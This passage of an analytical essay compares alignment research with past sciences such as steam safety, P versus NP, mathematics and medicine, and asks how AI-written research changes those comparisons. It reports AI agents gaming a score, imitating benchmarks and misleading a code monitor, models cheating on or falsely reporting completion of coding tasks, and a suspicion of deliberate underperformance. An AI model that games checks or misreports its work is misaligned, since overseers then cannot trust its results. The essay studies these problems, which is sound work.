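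The steam figures are also less certain than they appear in the table. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000–20,000 person-years, about two thirds of the total. That estimate assumes 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, but a constant number in that range would give 22,500–67,500 person-years. The 10,000–20,000 estimate makes sense only if there were far fewer inspectors for much of that time.

A commenter on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that researchers now get more done in a year than they did in the nineteenth century, because they have better tools and share results faster. Dearnaley answered that most of the progress behind his 10% guess happened in the past five years, so the guess already reflects modern productivity. This answers the objection to the guess, but not to his comparison with steam. If an alignment researcher gets as much done in a year as three Victorian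 engineers did, then 10,000 person-years of alignment work correspond to 30,000 of theirs, and by that point the engineers had made steam engines reasonably safe. Alignment would then look harder than it does in his comparison.

Dearnaley's method also makes no allowance for how much steam engineers learned from exploding boilers.

### Does the effort add up?

Adding up person-years makes sense only if the work accumulates towards the goal. People who compare alignment with P versus NP tend to deny that it does. According to Dearnaley, they think most current work won't help anyone control a superintelligent AI, and that success depends on some abstract advance that very few people are working on, or that nobody has thought of.

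He guesses that a solution to P versus NP will take 6,000–60,000 person-years in total, about as much as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. P versus NP still comes after Apollo on Olah's scale because it needs new ideas that are hard to get by hiring more people, and even hiring 400,000 people in 1975 could not have solved it.

Safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions and patching holes until the remaining risk is acceptable. Dearnaley expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or air safety more than cryptography, where a single discovery can matter much more. He admits he can't rule out that AI safety still lacks an idea it needs, as aircraft safety needed aerodynamics.

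Even useful work may not go faster with more people. Soares calls some research "serial" because one person has to think about it for years and each step depends on the last. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Suppose a problem needs 10,000 person-years of work, including a chain of steps that takes 15 years however many people help. A thousand people could do the rest in about ten years, but they would still need 15 years to finish the chain, and so would ten thousand people.

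Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more generally that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the labour or the means to divide it up, coordinate it and combine the results. Better tools can raise the second limit, so work that has to be done in sequence today may later be done in parallel.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher?

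The most recent detailed count appears to be Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* used the figure of 300 to argue that the effort was far too small for the problem.

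McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an intuitive guess for each. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Commenters thought some of these estimates were too low. One noticed that McAleese had also raised his figures for earlier years, apparently because he kept finding people he had missed, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher.

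McAleese's estimate of the growth rate is also uncertain. He modelled each organisation as if it had always been its present size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. He agreed that this makes the early figures too high. It therefore probably makes growth look slower than it was.

If technical safety had always grown at 21% a year and now had 600 people, they and their predecessors would have put in about

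600 / ln 1.21 ≈ 3,150 person-years.

That is a little below the bottom of Dearnaley's range, which is based on a deliberately broader definition that includes academics and people who spend part of their time on safety. The AI models' estimates of how much to add for them differed. Claude's ran from 3,800 to 12,600, while two of ChatGPT's ran from 9,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley could not explain the gap and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the task badly. A more ordinary explanation may be that nobody has defined where alignment research stops. Boiler inspectors and the people who wrote safety codes counted towards steam engine safety, so a like-for-like count should arguably include many of McAleese's 500 policy people.

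A much narrower definition of the field greatly changes the comparison. In McAleese's list, only 8 of the 600 technical researchers are in active groups working on agent foundations, the kind of theory that many supporters of the P versus NP comparison consider essential. Those groups and MIRI, whose technical work ended in 2024 according to the list, account for about 270 person-years. If only that work counts, alignment has received less than a tenth of the effort that mathematicians have put into P versus NP without solving it.

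The discussion under McAleese's count also shows how little headcount narrows the choice of reference class. One comment put the extremes at 1 person for Newton's law of gravitation and about 400,000 for Apollo. It then listed comparable modern projects, including the Human Genome Project with about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine with about 2,000, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. These numbers also came from ChatGPT. Most of the projects are famous successes, so they don't show how often that many people are enough.

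### When a field gets large

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that too many papers in a field can stop new ideas from catching on, although most people would expect a field with ten times as many papers to progress faster. They studied about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations between them, in 241 subjects.

In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared each year's top 50 in a subject with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 if the order stays the same, was about 0.25 in subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in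 those that published 100,000.

They also looked at whether new papers disrupted older work. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the papers it built on.

| Papers a year in the subject | Share that disrupt at all | Share that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers and reviewers with too much to read make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those and avoid ideas that don't fit. New ideas also interfere with one another, like avalanches on a sandpile. If you drop sand one grain at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if you pour it quickly, many small avalanches interfere and none spreads far. Physics Today's *It's all too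 much* (2021) called the explanation plausible.

The percentages make large fields look worse than they are. In the last column, 8.8% of 1,000 papers is 88 highly disruptive papers, while 0.6% of 100,000 is 600. The larger field has a hundred times as many papers but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which is a smaller share but still a larger number. A stable list of famous papers doesn't prove stagnation either. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has held first place since 1982, but it describes a way to measure protein, and biologists have discovered a great deal while using it.

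Fields may also settle down because they get older. A young field might try many approaches, find a good one, and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, say that they can't directly rule this out. When they adjusted for the calendar year and for differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Without those adjustments, the rise was about 0.25, so more than half of the apparent effect of size may come from something else. Size still seems to matter, and newcomers with different habits don't fully explain the change, because veteran researchers also cited the most famous papers more often as their field grew.

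By these standards, alignment research is probably still small. If 600 technical researchers each published two papers a year, they would produce 1,200. Annual output would reach 12,000 papers in about 12 years at 21% growth a year, or in under six at 50%. AI systems could increase it without any new researchers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay on information overload, puts growth in most disciplines at about 16-fold over fifty years. At 21% a year, alignment research would grow that much in under 15 years.

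Alignment researchers may not work in a small field. Many of them publish in machine learning, read its papers and depend on its methods. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. The same researcher could belong to a small field when working on agent foundations and to a very large one when training a model.

### Which comparisons survive rapid growth

Forecasts in calendar years do badly when a field is growing this fast. Dearnaley calculates that with 20% annual growth, the total work done in the field will be about 2.5 times today's in five years, which would raise his 10% estimate to 25%. If annual growth rose to 50%, the number of researchers would increase 7.6-fold over the same period, but the total work would increase only about fourfold because most of the newcomers would have just arrived. That would raise the estimate to about 40%, assuming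 newcomers are as productive as everyone else and the work is cumulative.

The comparisons with medicine and steam engine safety hold up well as the field grows, and may even improve, because many people can share the work of testing and inspection. Inspectors accounted for most of the labor in Dearnaley's steam estimate, while the groups that McAleese classes as doing evaluations have only about 100 of the 600 technical researchers. Growth would help much less if alignment is like theoretical physics and its important steps must be done one after another. Extra people also wouldn't settle disputes about superhuman systems that nobody can test.

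Growth is riskiest for a field that has no shared paradigm. When a field grows 21% a year, 44% of its researchers have joined within the past three years, even if nobody has left. At 50% a year, the figure is 70%. Newcomers have to learn which problems matter, and the easiest guide is the papers that are already famous. If Chu and Evans are right, the field could end up with a stable set of classic papers, which would look much like a paradigm to outsiders, before it has a theory that makes reliable predictions.

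A better count of researchers would improve the comparison, but a better estimate of the share of the work already done would improve it far more. If the 10,000 person-years in the middle of Dearnaley's range were 40% of the total, alignment would need 25,000, about the same as steam engine safety. If they were 10%, it would need 100,000, and if they were 0.3%, it would need 3.3 million, as much as Apollo. Dearnaley is confident that the share is below 40%, but his reasons for thinking it is well above 0.3% are mostly intuitive.

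## What AI-written research does to the comparisons

A person-year is a poor unit for work that AI systems do. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had proposed 1,601 training methods for reducing bad behaviour in models. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, alignment researchers could soon have far more results than they can read. Most of the past sciences they compare their field with never had this problem, because people wrote up results about as fast as other people could check them.

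The closest precedent is probably the labelling of genes. DNA sequencing has sped up since the 1990s, but finding out what a protein does can still take months of laboratory work. So software looks for the most similar protein with a known function and copies its label. By 2022 the main public database held more than 200 million protein sequences, of which human curators had reviewed fewer than 600,000.

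In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked the database labels for 37 well-studied enzyme families. In databases that relied on automatic labelling, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the larger groups these families belong to. In the database that curators had reviewed, the rate was close to zero for most families. Copying labels made the problem worse, because many matching labels could come from the same mistake.

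Biologists coped by keeping the reviewed entries separate, and they could tolerate the remaining errors because a wrong label usually just leads to a failed experiment. A wrong conclusion about whether an AI system is safe could do much more harm.

### Why errors could be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe, and give five reasons why people will find it harder to catch errors in this research than in human work, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

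The first is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. If a draft has ten errors and reviewers would spot eight of them, training that removes those eight makes the draft much better, but reviewers will then find nothing wrong with it and may conclude that it has no errors.

Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might design a test for hidden goals and save it in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model under test could spot a test from clues that no human reviewer would check.

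Another reason is that many agents run on the same model, so their mistakes are more alike than those of human researchers. There will also be far more studies, which makes it harder to trace what they have in common and pressures reviewers to read quickly.

Finally, a method for aligning a superhuman AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Human authors also write to please reviewers, and gene databases already had too many entries and copied mistakes. There are fewer precedents for mistakes unlike those humans make and for arguments humans can't understand. Bowkis and colleagues support the general worry with figures from coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of these, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today. The forecast that these errors will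 become harder to catch is plausible, especially once agents start designing the metrics that other agents optimise, and a flaw in a metric affects every study that uses it.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people combine studies, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers that rely on the same theory. When studies share mistakes, each extra one adds little, as some invented numbers illustrate.

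Suppose a safe model passes any one study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.45, so each pass is twice as likely if the model is safe. Someone who starts from even odds and sees ten independent passes should put the odds that the model is safe at 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is unsafe.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that it has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, an unsafe model passes every study as easily as a safe one, with probability 0.9. The calculation becomes:

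- Chance of ten passes if the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.
- Chance of ten passes if it is unsafe: 0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.070.
- Chance that it is unsafe, given ten passes: 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.349) = 17%.

The ten results are the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is about 170 times as high. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance it is unsafe, if they share the assumption |
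|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

After ten passes, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the assumption, so another 90 studies by agents relying on it would add almost nothing. Varying the assumptions would be much better. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to about 5%.

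In practice, researchers don't have a list of the assumptions. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously connected, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

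Safeguards have the same problem. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

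Chen and colleagues ran an early test of how well AI agents do alignment research. It covered ten model failures: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to fulfill harmful requests) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that a model reads).

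For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results, much as psychologists do when they preregister a study. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model. The score combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to help on all of them. The agents could read one another's results on a shared forum.

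The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the open-ended audits. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

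Some agents exploited this randomness. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts, and none became a method that the study reports. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it had built training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

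The automatic checks had gaps too. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the test had so few questions that the check could miss any drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop alone could have been chance. If the drops were independent, all ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, but the pattern suggests that the methods made the model worse at following instructions.

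In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a small example of a model helping to align a more capable one, and it went well by the available measures.

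Those measures made this a favourable case. People had already identified the ten failures and built benchmarks for them, and an agent could learn within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because it avoids the open-ended judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. One version of the study has the more careful title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An agent has nothing to optimise if nobody has noticed the failure yet. Feedback would also be much slower for a failure that appears only after days of work. An agent can run 96 half-hour trials in two days, but only about ten three-day trials in a month.

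### How mathematicians handled the flood

The number of AI-written results in mathematics increased enormously in 2026. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems. Mathematicians coped better than researchers in most other fields could, because a computer can check a proof.

The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that wherever this function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions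 ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released no version for human readers.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. It gives four reasons:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
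- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, including independent ones written in different programming languages, accepted it.

This proof is far too long for people to read, and it may well contain arguments that few of them could follow. Bowkis and colleagues give both as reasons to expect errors to go unnoticed, but they hardly matter here. Using several separately written checkers also deals with correlated mistakes, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Only the first of their reasons depends heavily on human judgement, and it concerns a statement of a line or two and the definitions behind it.

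Alignment researchers can use the same tools for their theorems, but not to show that a model is safe, because nobody has solved Aaronson's problem of stating that claim mathematically.

Even in mathematics, once a proof has been checked, someone still has to decide whether the result matters and explain it to everyone else. The mathematician Terence Tao warns of "proof overload", in which results arrive faster than people can review and process them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

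Many of the young mathematicians who would vet the statements that computers prove are unhappy. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all of whom answered before OpenAI's October release. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Respondents with different views of AI in mathematics shared some worries, including the strain on reviewing. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that 77% felt less motivated to do research. The survey was informal, and Brandenberger and colleagues warn against generalising from it. But if many young mathematicians do leave, fewer people will be able to do this vetting.

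### Ideas waiting for a test

Scientists who need laboratories can't clear their backlog of hypotheses with a proof checker. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced. The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

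Codreanu gives the example of a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system. Gene databases skipped this testing when they copied labels.

Empirical alignment research falls between these cases. Researchers can test a new training method on a small model in less time than biologists need to test a protein, but they cannot test claims about superhuman systems by experiment. Unless researchers gain more capacity to test, AI could leave them with a backlog of untested theories, or they might be tempted to treat the theories as established because so many papers reach the same conclusions.

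### Can AI do the checking too?

AI reviewers are the obvious answer to too much AI-written research, because they can read as fast as AI authors can write. There is some evidence that this works. A human, Alessandro Masullo, released a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge's release. Torres reports that readers using AI found apparent problems in it within hours. In Anthropic's study, AI monitors read the code of every method, which would have taken people far longer.

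Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the large share of alignment research that resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. Other fields will also need to evaluate AI-written work, and he expects this to attract a lot of effort. But he notes that mistakes may matter less in those fields, and that their solutions could arrive too late to help with alignment or may not help with conceptual research.

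AI reviewers can also share the blind spots of the AI models whose work they review. In the Anthropic study, Claude models wrote the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating and judged the audits. If every Claude model makes the same mistake, having Claude check the work repeatedly is like adding more studies that rest on the same assumption. Using models from different companies should help, though these have learned from much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them with AI help.

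Faster research and review may still not be enough. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that progress in alignment depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold the research back more than a lack of intelligence does. It disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities, which leads some forecasters to expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6–12 months.

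If a safety study takes eight weeks of research and four weeks of review and approval, agents that do the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 weeks to 4.8. Even instant research would leave the four weeks of review and approval. AI might shorten the review too, but someone must have the authority to delay a release when a reviewer finds a problem.

Mathematics also supports the paper's argument. The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof in a day, but only after spending years building Mathlib, agreeing on definitions and writing independent checkers. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable, and a smarter model would not by itself give them an accepted way to decide whose safety evidence to trust.

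### Which comparisons still hold

A comparison with a past science holds up best when that science's way of checking results doesn't depend on who produced them. A proof checker works the same way on a theorem from Claude as on any other, so the comparison with mathematics and theoretical computer science holds up well, at least for theorems. It may even become more useful, because AI makes proofs easier to produce and leaves people more time to work on definitions.

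The comparison with medicine still partly holds. A randomised trial works just as well on a treatment that an AI invented. But medicine's figures for how often established practices fail come from treatments that people devised and doctors already used, so they may be a poor guide to methods that agents selected from hundreds of candidates for their benchmark scores. An alignment team that takes the comparison seriously would test the selected method again on new data before believing the size of the improvement.

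AI makes the comparison with physics less reassuring. An elegant theory that fits the known facts used to be impressive partly because people could think of so few elegant theories. If agents can write thousands, some will fit by luck, so Ngo's demand for predictions made in advance becomes more important.

AI could make a field look as if it has a shared paradigm when it doesn't. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from the existing literature, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used one kind of training. The agents had scores to guide them, so they could change approach on some other failures when something else worked better. Without scores, thousands of papers might follow the same few ideas, and Chu and Evans found something similar in large fields of human research. Agreement among AI-written papers would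 then be weak evidence that the field had matured.

The comparison to fields without decisive experiments becomes more worrying when AI writes the research. Millidge argued that such fields have too many plausible arguments and too little evidence to choose between them. AI can produce arguments much faster than evidence, and training on human approval may make the wrong arguments more convincing.

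AI-written research weakens comparisons based on time or labour the most. If agents do most of the work, we can't infer much about how long alignment will take from the century engineers took to get from the steam engine to thermodynamics, or from the millions of person-years behind Apollo. A better unit might be the number of independent tests that a theory could have failed, since running more copies of the same agent doesn't automatically increase that number.
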